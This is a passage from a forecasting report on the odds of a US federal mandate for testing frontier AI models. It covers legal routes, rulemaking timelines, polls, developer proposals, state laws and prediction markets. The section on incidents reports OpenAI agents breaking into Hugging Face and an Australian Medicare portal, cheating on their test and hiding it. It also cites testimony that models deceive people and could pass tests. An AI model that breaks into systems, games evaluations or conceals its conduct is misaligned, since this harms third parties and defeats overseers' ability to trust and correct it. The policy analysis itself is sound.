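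Commerce could turn the same idea into a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests listing the models of concern in a temporary export category, 0Y521, which Commerce used in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images. Commerce could put every model above the NSA's cyber threshold in this category, require a licence for foreign access, and waive that requirement for any model that CAISI had tested. Nearly every large developer would then submit its models, because few could afford to lose their foreign customers.

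Requiring testing under existing law is probably the most practical way to create something like a mandate without Congress. It is about as likely as not to count under the model question. Foreigners living in the United States are users in the United States, which supports a Yes, but a developer could lawfully release an untested model to Americans alone.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. It is better suited than export law to controlling remote access, since US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the act to require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The proposal was not final when Biden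 left office.

However, the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about the act, holding in February 2026 that it does not let a president impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports. A duty to test models before releasing them to Americans would stretch the text further, because the act covers dealings in which a foreigner has some interest.

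### Federal purchasing

The government has much more freedom to require testing of the AI it buys. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, and that July Trump ordered them to buy only language models that met his standards of political neutrality. A similar condition could require CAISI tests for every model sold to the government. It would not count as a mandate, but it could be ready within months.

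Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much pressure the government can apply as a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The law firm Jones Walker contrasted the government's 72-hour ultimatum and subsequent blacklist with ordinary regulation.

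In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech and called the government's record "slim". In September, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

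Courts have been wary of federal purchasing rules that regulate more than what the government buys. In 2021 Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, and several courts blocked the rule because a law on efficient purchasing did not clearly allow a public health measure. A rule that made contractors test all their models, including those they never sold to the government, would be open to the same objection.

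### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. If a developer publicly promised to test every model for biological risks and then released one untested, the commission could sue for deception. It could not bring that case against a developer that had made no promise to test.

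The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it shows that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Releasing an untested frontier model might meet that test after a disaster, but before one, the commission would struggle to prove that injury was likely, especially if the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would not be the developer's customers.

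Most FTC cases end in an agreement with one company. In 2023 the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC can also demand information from a group of companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven firms with companion chatbots to explain how they tested for harm to children, but it did not require them to run new tests.

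The FTC takes unusually long to make a general rule on unfair practices, because Congress added steps to its procedure in 1975. The commission began work in 2019 on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel and finished it in October 2024. An appeals court threw the rule out in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped one of the required analyses. The current commission has also been lenient with AI firms. In December 2025 it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, citing Trump's AI policy.

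### How long a regulation takes

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 regulations in 2009. They took about four years on average to complete, ranging from roughly one year to nearly 14. Most were large and contested, so a short rule on a few AI companies could be faster.

Even without serious delay, an agency could take 22 months to issue a rule. It might spend six months drafting a proposal, followed by three months of White House review and two months of public comment. Sorting through the comments and revising the rule might take another eight months, and a second White House review three more.

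A rule with large economic effects normally cannot take effect until 60 days after it is published. A rule counts for the model question once it is published, but it meets the strict definition only once it is in force, so rulemaking would have to start earlier to meet that definition.

| Pace | Latest start to publish by 19 January 2029 | Latest start to be in force by 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
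| One year | January 2028 | November 2027 |
| 22 months | March 2027 | January 2027 |
| Four years | January 2025 | November 2024 |

If no rule has been proposed by the spring of 2028, forecasters can therefore almost ignore the ordinary procedure. Other routes are much quicker. Rules under the Defense Production Act need only 30 days of comment, and most export rules need none. In January 2025, Commerce issued Biden's export rule on model weights as an interim final rule, asking for comments only afterwards. An export rule on AI testing could similarly appear in the last week of Trump's term.

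Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. He also said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, so his bureau may not write those rules quickly.

### Loper Bright and the Congressional Review Act

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous 40 years, they had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. In this case, herring fishermen had objected to a rule that made them pay for federal monitors on their boats, because the statute was unclear about who should pay.

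A developer told to pay for outside evaluators under the Defense Production Act of 1950 could make much the same complaint as the fishermen in *Loper Bright*. That decision would therefore make a testing rule under the act harder to defend in court, and probably one from the FTC as well. An agency's rule is easier to defend where Congress has expressly left the decision to the agency, as the FRONTIER Act would do with its minimum requirements for safety plans.

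The ruling may matter less for export controls, even though their legal basis is shaky. Congress exempted most export decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies, so a company has to argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers or violated the Constitution. In June 2025 the Supreme Court compared the first kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that rarely succeeds. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess presidents on national security. A company might therefore lose its case even if it would probably win on the meaning of "export".

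Congress can cancel a recent regulation under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. This takes a simple majority in each chamber, with no need for 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The act poses little threat to a testing rule in 2027 or 2028, when Democrats will control Congress and Trump would have to sign the cancellation of his own administration's rule. But the next Congress can also review any rule finished in roughly the last five months of 2028. If it cancels one, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new law, which gives supporters a reason not to rush out a weak rule in late 2028.

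Once the rule was issued, a court ruling or cancellation would not change the answer to the model question, but either would matter much more for the strict definition.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

Kessler told the House committee that assessing frontier models was CAISI's job. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, which would pay for 50 technical employees at $300,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has about £66 million a year.

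CAISI has managed more than 40 evaluations on this scale, but under voluntary agreements it can choose which models to examine and how deeply. Under a mandate, it would have to test every covered model on a deadline and defend the results if a developer sued. It might also depend on computing power and technical staff from the companies it tested. Anthropic offered both for government evaluations after the June episode.

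A president could avoid the problem by requiring developers to run the tests themselves or hire someone else to run them, and having CAISI read the results. An agency could enforce this version of the requirement soonest.

### The chance of a mandate without Congress

There is a 10% chance that Trump will decide to require testing. If he does, there is perhaps a 60% chance that his administration will use existing law to adopt a measure that meets the terms of the model question before he leaves office, which makes 6% overall. His lawyers are a bigger obstacle than the risk that a court would stop him in time. They would probably steer him towards letters to single companies, purchasing conditions or an export rule that covers only foreign users, since each is easier to defend than a general testing requirement and gets the government most of what it wants.

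Under the strict definition, which excludes executive orders, the chance of a mandate without a new statute is about 2%.

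## Incidents, public opinion, companies and state laws

A law requiring testing would need support from at least four Republican senators and probably Trump's signature, while an executive order would require Trump to change his mind. Pressure from outside Washington could bring about either. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, most voters want stricter rules, OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed compulsory testing, and three large states have passed their own laws on frontier AI.

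### Incidents involving AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking ability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating.

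A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Incidents can help to produce a mandate because members of Congress then have to answer questions about a danger that specialists have described for years. In September, senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*,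 2026). He then chaired the hearing on 30 September at which Painter testified. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

Hawley's reaction is weak evidence that the break-in changed minds, because he had introduced his testing bill ten months before it. Ted Cruz is a better example. In 2025 he tried to stop states from regulating AI without offering any federal safety duties in return, but by mid-September 2026 he and John Thune were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Bad polls or the spring's alarm over Claude Mythos might explain the change, but the Democrats' victory cannot, since the election was seven weeks away. Trump changed his position much less. He called concern about AI danger a hoax in September, then responded with a voluntary accord. The Medicare breach seems to have had little effect in Washington.

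It is also unclear whether either incident supports requiring tests before release. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a law that only required more tests might not have prevented the attack. At the hearing Hawley talked mostly about liability, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, meaning a company would pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Australia's long wait for the news is mainly an argument for prompt incident reporting. More incidents like these would therefore raise the chance of some frontier AI law more than the chance of a testing mandate.

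An attack by criminals using a released model would be a more direct argument for testing. At the hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told senators about an attempted break-in at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the network that controls the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility was no longer using its default passwords. Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

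There is perhaps a 25% chance that, before the end of 2028, an attack or accident involving AI kills several people in the United States or shuts down an essential service for days. If such an incident would double the chance of a mandate, a forecast that accounts for this possibility should be 1.25 times as high as one that assumes no incident. If the period passes without one, the forecast should fall by about a fifth.

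### What voters want

Most Americans tell pollsters they support something close to a testing mandate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

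Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). News about rogue agents that month may have raised support. The wording probably raised it too, since few people object to "independent" or "safety". But the question mentioned slower development as a possible downside, which makes the result more convincing than one from a plain question about regulation.

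Other polls from the same weeks found opinion leaning the same way. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations (quoted in Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). But according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

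Republican voters are less worried about AI than Democrats, but not by enough to make supporting a testing law politically risky for a Republican senator. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

It is much less certain whether the issue decides votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in November, but not the most important issue. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican.

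Data centres are also a separate issue from model testing. People object to them because of electricity prices and their effects on neighbourhoods, and Congress could respond with a bill on electricity prices that doesn't address dangerous AI capabilities. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party could try to win over voters who trust neither by passing a safety law, but members of Congress have seen no sign yet that they would lose their seats without one.

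A large majority can achieve little when an issue decides few of its members' votes, as happened with background checks for gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans supported checks on all sales after the killing of 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. Four months later, a bipartisan Senate amendment to extend the checks got 54 votes, short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but they were organised and chose candidates based on the issue. AI has no comparable bloc of voters on either side, so a testing law faces less resistance than gun control did but also has less pressure behind it.

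### What the developers have proposed

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal testing, eight days apart. When companies ask Congress to regulate them, hesitant members have political cover to support a law, because it is harder to argue that the law would destroy the industry.

OpenAI's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduced with comments, would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory without letting it block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The requirement would begin only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". For the model question, a law must set a date no later than 31 December 2030 for the rules or the duty, so a law copied from the blueprint would not count unless Congress added such a date.

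An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published with the company's framework, compared its plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. The government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) is more tentative, but it firmly recommends that developers be required to test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three) and face civil penalties if they don't. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models.

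The framework presents the power to block releases only as a set of options, and acknowledges that lawmakers could start with something lighter. Under one option, an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the evaluator lacked time, access or independence, or if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Congress could bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk, or require it to go to court first. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, decides for itself whether an aircraft is safe. Even without the power to block, a law based on the framework's firm recommendations would probably count under the model question, since it would require tests and penalize developers that skipped them.

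Google and Meta have not supported compulsory testing as clearly as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Google DeepMind has an agreement with CAISI, and in March 2025 Google asked the White House to support displacing state laws on frontier models. Meta has no such agreement, and in 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

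The two proposals have so far had limited influence on Republican drafts. Altman met congressional leaders in the week OpenAI published its blueprint, but the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced seven weeks later, did not make CAISI evaluation compulsory. The bills closer to Anthropic's position came after the election and mostly have Democratic sponsors. The proposals' main value to supporters is probably that Trump would find it difficult to describe a law as an attack on American AI companies if the largest of them had asked for it.

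### Campaign money in 2026

The same companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterms. AI political committees put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of these committees were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate.

Two networks dominated political spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has substantial backing from Anthropic. OpenAI's position is hard to read because the company has asked for mandatory evaluations while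 its president has financed a group that campaigns against strict rules.

The table draws on race results in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and on Stan's account of the New York primary.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
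| South Carolina, Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 for Susan Collins, a Republican | Collins lost |
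| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

Published totals differ somewhat, partly because trackers cover different groups and dates. For the South Carolina race, Stan gives $4.8 million and Rouhandeh (2026) gives $4.5 million in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

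Campaign spending can block a law by making members of Congress afraid to vote for it. The crypto industry showed how in 2024, when its committees spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who then lost his Senate seat. In 2026 they spent more than $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the crypto committees. The same is presumably true of the AI committees. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

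The defeats do not show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most of the losers were Republicans in an election that Democrats won easily, and Republicans backed by the safety side also lost. The New York primary is more informative because both main candidates were Democrats. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future could reasonably claim to have defeated him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the group spent over $8 million without electing an opponent of regulation.

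Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left of a fund that began at around $100 million, and its donors can easily refill it for 2028. The members of Congress it supports might still support a testing mandate, because the network wants a national law.

### State laws

Three states regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

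| Law | Safety plan | Serious incidents | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow it | Report within 15 days | Publish a report on each new model and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow it | Report within 72 hours | Register with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow it | Report to the state | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

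The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York deadlines and registration, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

None of the three laws lists tests that every developer must run before release. California's comes fairly close by requiring a large developer's report on a new model to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but the developer chooses the assessments in its own safety plan. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law.

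Differing state laws could hasten a federal one because companies dislike complying with several sets of rules. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues, more optimistically, that similar laws in large states should make a single national regime easier to establish. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out the rules and Congress adopts them.

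Something similar happened with car exhaust. California set the first emission standards for new cars in the 1960s, and other states began to consider their own. Carmakers had resisted regulation, but they came to prefer one federal standard to many state ones. In 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California keep stricter rules.

Data breach laws are a less encouraging precedent for federal action. California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data in 2002, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. Congress has still not passed a general federal version. The state laws differ, but a large company can write one procedure that satisfies the strictest of them, so the differences are only a minor inconvenience.

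Frontier AI laws currently resemble data breach laws more than car emission standards. Two emission standards might force a carmaker to build two engines, but an AI developer can comply with several states' laws by publishing one safety plan and reporting every incident within 72 hours. Complying would become harder if a state required its own tests before release, especially if two states required different tests. California's planned system of independent verification could cause the first serious conflict.

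State laws have clearly influenced Congress, since the main House drafts borrowed their requirements for safety plans and incident reports. But a federal law copied from state laws would probably not require testing. This "reverse federalism" therefore raises the chance of a yes much more under the broad definition than under the model question.

### Competition with China

Competition with China is the argument that most often makes members of both parties hesitate. At the September hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, replied that a government that restricts the internet so severely was unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Peters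 and Ernst both leave the Senate in January, but many of their colleagues share the concern.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a pause than against a test. If every new model had to wait 30 days for CAISI to test it, each release would come 30 days later, but the delays would not accumulate, because the developer could train the next model in the meantime. A six-month lead over a Chinese competitor would shrink to five months in public products but remain six months in the laboratory. A licence with no deadline could cause a much longer delay. Congress could also require testing of any model offered to American users, including those from Chinese developers.

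Voters care about competition with China but do not seem to think it rules out safety measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% called it important to stay ahead of China, while 81% put safety before innovation. Claims Journal noted that respondents did not have to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. In a poll that came closer to that choice, voters in Iowa and Ohio preferred safety measures to winning the AI race, according to *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026).

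The argument still carries great weight with Trump, who gave America's lead as his reason for calling off the May signing.

### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% as investors sold AI shares. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November.

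Opponents of a mandate can use falling share prices to argue that Congress should not burden an industry in trouble. Rouhandeh notes that the administration has bet its economic platform on AI, so Trump has political reasons to listen. Members of Congress who have just heard from constituents about their retirement savings may listen too.

But a testing duty would cost little compared with what worries investors. The $100 million a year that the June House draft proposed for CAISI is tiny next to the cost of data centres, and a limit on building those would hurt chip companies far more than a month of tests. Poorer companies also have less to spend on elections. There is no clear sign yet that the fall has changed anyone's position on testing, and the three strictest bills all appeared after the worst day. A recession blamed on AI regulation, however, could easily push testing off the agenda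 in 2027.

### Whether the tests are good enough to require

Supporters of a mandate argue that a developer takes most of the profit from an early release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes badly, so even a careful company has reason to test too little when its competitors are about to launch. Voluntary agreements stop working once a company leaves them. The government can also test for some things that companies can't, because it holds classified information about weapons and foreign hackers.

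The most serious objection is technical. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control or how far AI systems are improving themselves, and even tests for biological and cyber capabilities lack accepted methods. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research warned that models sometimes knowingly deceive people and that researchers had no reliable way to monitor models whose written reasoning humans can't follow. A deceptive model might pass a required test and go on sale with apparent official approval.

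Weak tests could also protect the leading developers from competition. The institute warns that required evaluations would make it harder for a startup to join them, and that whoever writes the measurements decides in practice what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the measurements together with the firms it evaluates.

Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet. It proposes requiring developers to run their own tests now, having outsiders check the results, and letting an agency update the requirements. Congress took a similar approach in the 1938 drug law, which required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying particular experiments, and the methods improved over the following decades. Opponents can fairly reply that a simple animal experiment would have exposed the poison that led to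 that law, while nobody has an equally simple test for deception by AI models.

The objection is therefore persuasive for some dangers, such as loss of control, but weak for others, such as cyberattacks. CAISI already tests models for cyber capabilities, and the NSA has a classified benchmark for them, so a law requiring only cyber tests could take effect quickly. A law on loss of control would have to wait for better science or accept poor tests until then. The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the evaluations itself without first building an industry of private assessors.

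The immaturity of safety tests is more likely to change the wording of a mandate than to prevent one. Companies could accept a bill that gave an agency two years to write the standards, because it would have no immediate effect. Cautious Democrats such as Zoe Lofgren might accept it too. Such a bill would almost certainly not meet the strict definition, because two years from any realistic signing date is after January 2029.

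## What forecasting platforms have said, and their record

Metaculus users have put the chance of a federal mandate for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 at between 25% and 35%. This is the closest published forecast to this report's question because it has the same deadline. More than 160 people have contributed to it. Forecasts on related questions vary much more, and a few are above 80%.

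### The published probabilities

The safety-checks question was at 35% on Metaculus in August 2025. It had fallen to 25% by October, when 114 people had forecast, and was back at 35% in June 2026. The table compares its June figure with those of five other Metaculus questions.

| Metaculus question | October 2025 | June 2026 | Forecasters, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks mandated before 20 January 2029 | 25% | 35% | 167 |
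| Government veto over frontier deployment before 2028 | 10% | 30% | 99 |
| Evaluation by accredited bodies mandatory before 2035 | 45% | 45% | 34 |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without third-party evaluation | 60% | 75% | 63 |
| Law requiring cybersecurity for AI models before 2030 | 85% | 85% | 59 |
| New law regulating open-source AI more tightly than closed, before 2028 | 72% | 33% | 72 |

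The June figures predate the Hugging Face break-in, the midterms and the strict bills of November and December, so forecasters might well give a mandate a higher chance now. They would also have to consider the September accord, in which Trump again chose a voluntary scheme.

The Astral Codex Ten contest question, on any new federal AI safety requirement during 2026, attracted many more forecasters. In late July, 820 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 21%. Traders on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* put it at 26% in May.

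Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reports that the price of a Kalshi contract on whether a law regulating language models would be enacted in 2026 implied a 32% chance in March. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* gives 17% for the same contract on 3 June. A similar Polymarket contract stood at 30% on 18 May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2026). Neither contract lists testing as a qualifying provision. Kalshi also counts only bills that Congress.gov shows as law, so an executive order would not count.

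The highest figures for a testing requirement come from Manifold, the play-money site. One market there gave a 69% chance that a national safety law would be in force before 2029. Another, *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models*, gave an 82% chance of such requirements by 2028. Only four people had traded in the first market and six in the second.

### Why the figures are so far apart

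Differences in wording explain part of the spread. The contest question, for example, counts incident reporting, which is easier to enact than testing. But the two Manifold figures are harder to defend because both markets have stricter conditions than the Metaculus question. One requires an evaluation that could block a model's release, and the other requires independent audits as well as tests. Their probabilities should be below Metaculus's 35%, but they are about twice that.

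A better explanation is that almost nobody was trading. Manifold showed the same prices for this market in April and December 2025. With about two weeks of 2025 left, the market still gave a 34% chance that a safety law would be in force before 2026. It also gave a 69% chance for a law before 2029 but only 66% for one before 2030, which is inconsistent because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. A trader could have profited by correcting either mistake, but only in play money.

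Betting real money does little to make a forecast more reliable when the amounts are small. ClearMarket recorded $31 of trading in 24 hours on the Kalshi contract and about $7,100 in total. The Polymarket contract was busier, with 597 traders and about $96,000 of trading by June, according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. Even so, its implied probability fell seven points in one day, to 23%, on about $150 of trading, according to Orrery.

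Distant deadlines weaken the incentive further. Suppose a contract on the model question sold for 35 cents in December 2026, and a trader was confident that the right price was 31 cents. The trader could buy No for 65 cents and expect to receive 69 cents on average in January 2029, a gain of about 6% over 25 months, or less than 3% a year. A savings account might pay more, so the trader would probably leave the price alone unless the exchange paid interest. If the right price were 25 cents, the expected gain would be about 7% a year, but the trader would still have to lock up the money for two years and risk a dispute over the criteria.

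Metaculus forecasters don't have to lock up money, but they compete for scores and reputation and may wait until 2029 for the result on this question. Some will enter a number once and rarely revisit it.

### Checking the forecasts against each other

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. If an event has probability p of happening within t years, and the chance is the same each year, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t). The 35% forecast for safety checks had about 2.6 years left in June 2026, so its yearly rate is 1 − 0.65^(1/2.6), or about 15%.

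| Event | Probability | Years left at the time | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new AI safety requirement in 2026 | 21% | 0.4 | 42% |
| Cybersecurity law for AI models | 85% | 3.6 | 41% |
| Government veto over deployment | 30% | 1.6 | 21% |
| Mandated safety checks | 35% | 2.6 | 15% |
| Evaluation by accredited bodies | 45% | 8.6 | 7% |

Forecasters mostly gave broad requirements a higher yearly rate than narrow ones, as one would expect. The exception is the veto, which they gave a higher yearly rate than a duty to run tests, even though a veto is a more drastic power.

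If a veto created by the end of 2027 had an 80% chance of also making safety checks mandatory, the 30% forecast for a veto would account for 24 of the 35 percentage points for mandatory checks. That leaves 11 points for every other route to a mandate, including anything that happens in 2028. In the 76% of cases where a veto doesn't bring a mandate by the end of 2027, the chance of getting one by another route is therefore 11 in 76, or about 14%. The same calculation with the October 2025 figures gives 18%. On this assumption, forecasters had come to see a mandate by another route as slightly less likely, and one that came with a veto as much more likely.

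The forecast that the government will get a veto over model releases is probably too high. OpenAI has asked for mandatory tests without a veto, and Trump would find such a law much easier to sign. The forecast may have risen because of news in May that the White House was studying an order requiring developers to prove new models safe before release. Trump's June order then disclaimed any such power.

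In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 72% chance that a new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed AI before 2028, but only a 25% chance of mandated safety checks by a later date. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because a law could restrict open-source models without requiring any checks. But 72% was still strangely high, because the law would have to get through a Congress that had agreed on very little about AI. Perhaps some users instead forecast which kind of model a law would treat more strictly if one passed. By June 2026, the open-source forecast had fallen to 33%.

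Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20%, close to the 25% forecast that autumn for required safety checks. Taking over a company is a far bigger step than making it run tests, so the small gap between the two forecasts needs an explanation.

Other pairs of forecasts are more consistent. The probability on sandman's question about releases without a third-party evaluation rose from 60% to 75% in the same months that the forecast probability of a mandate rose. Both forecasts can be right, because a mandate might let developers test their own models.

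### Expert panels

The most recent expert forecast, reported by Oscar in December 2026 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, comes from a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, would cause a delay of a year or more in developing AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

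Four forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that the government would require a delay of at least one month, and four gave 55–70%. The average would be about 45%, which none of the eight forecast. Those in the lower group tended to expect very capable AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to act.

These figures aren't forecasts of a testing mandate, because state governments could also cause the delay and a law could require tests without slowing development. But the obstacle to federal action that the panel identified also applies to a testing bill, which needs either the president's support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

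A panel's single forecast can also be very uncertain. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts. They gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. A realistic interval around the Metaculus forecast of 35% would probably be similarly wide.

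*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, RAND, March 2026) asked 16 experts to rate 11 kinds of policy. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, the experts thought nearly all the policies desirable but saw serious political and practical obstacles to mandatory measures. They were more hopeful about voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks. The study was published before Anthropic announced Mythos and before Democrats won Congress, so the experts' political judgements are out of date.

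### The record on federal AI law

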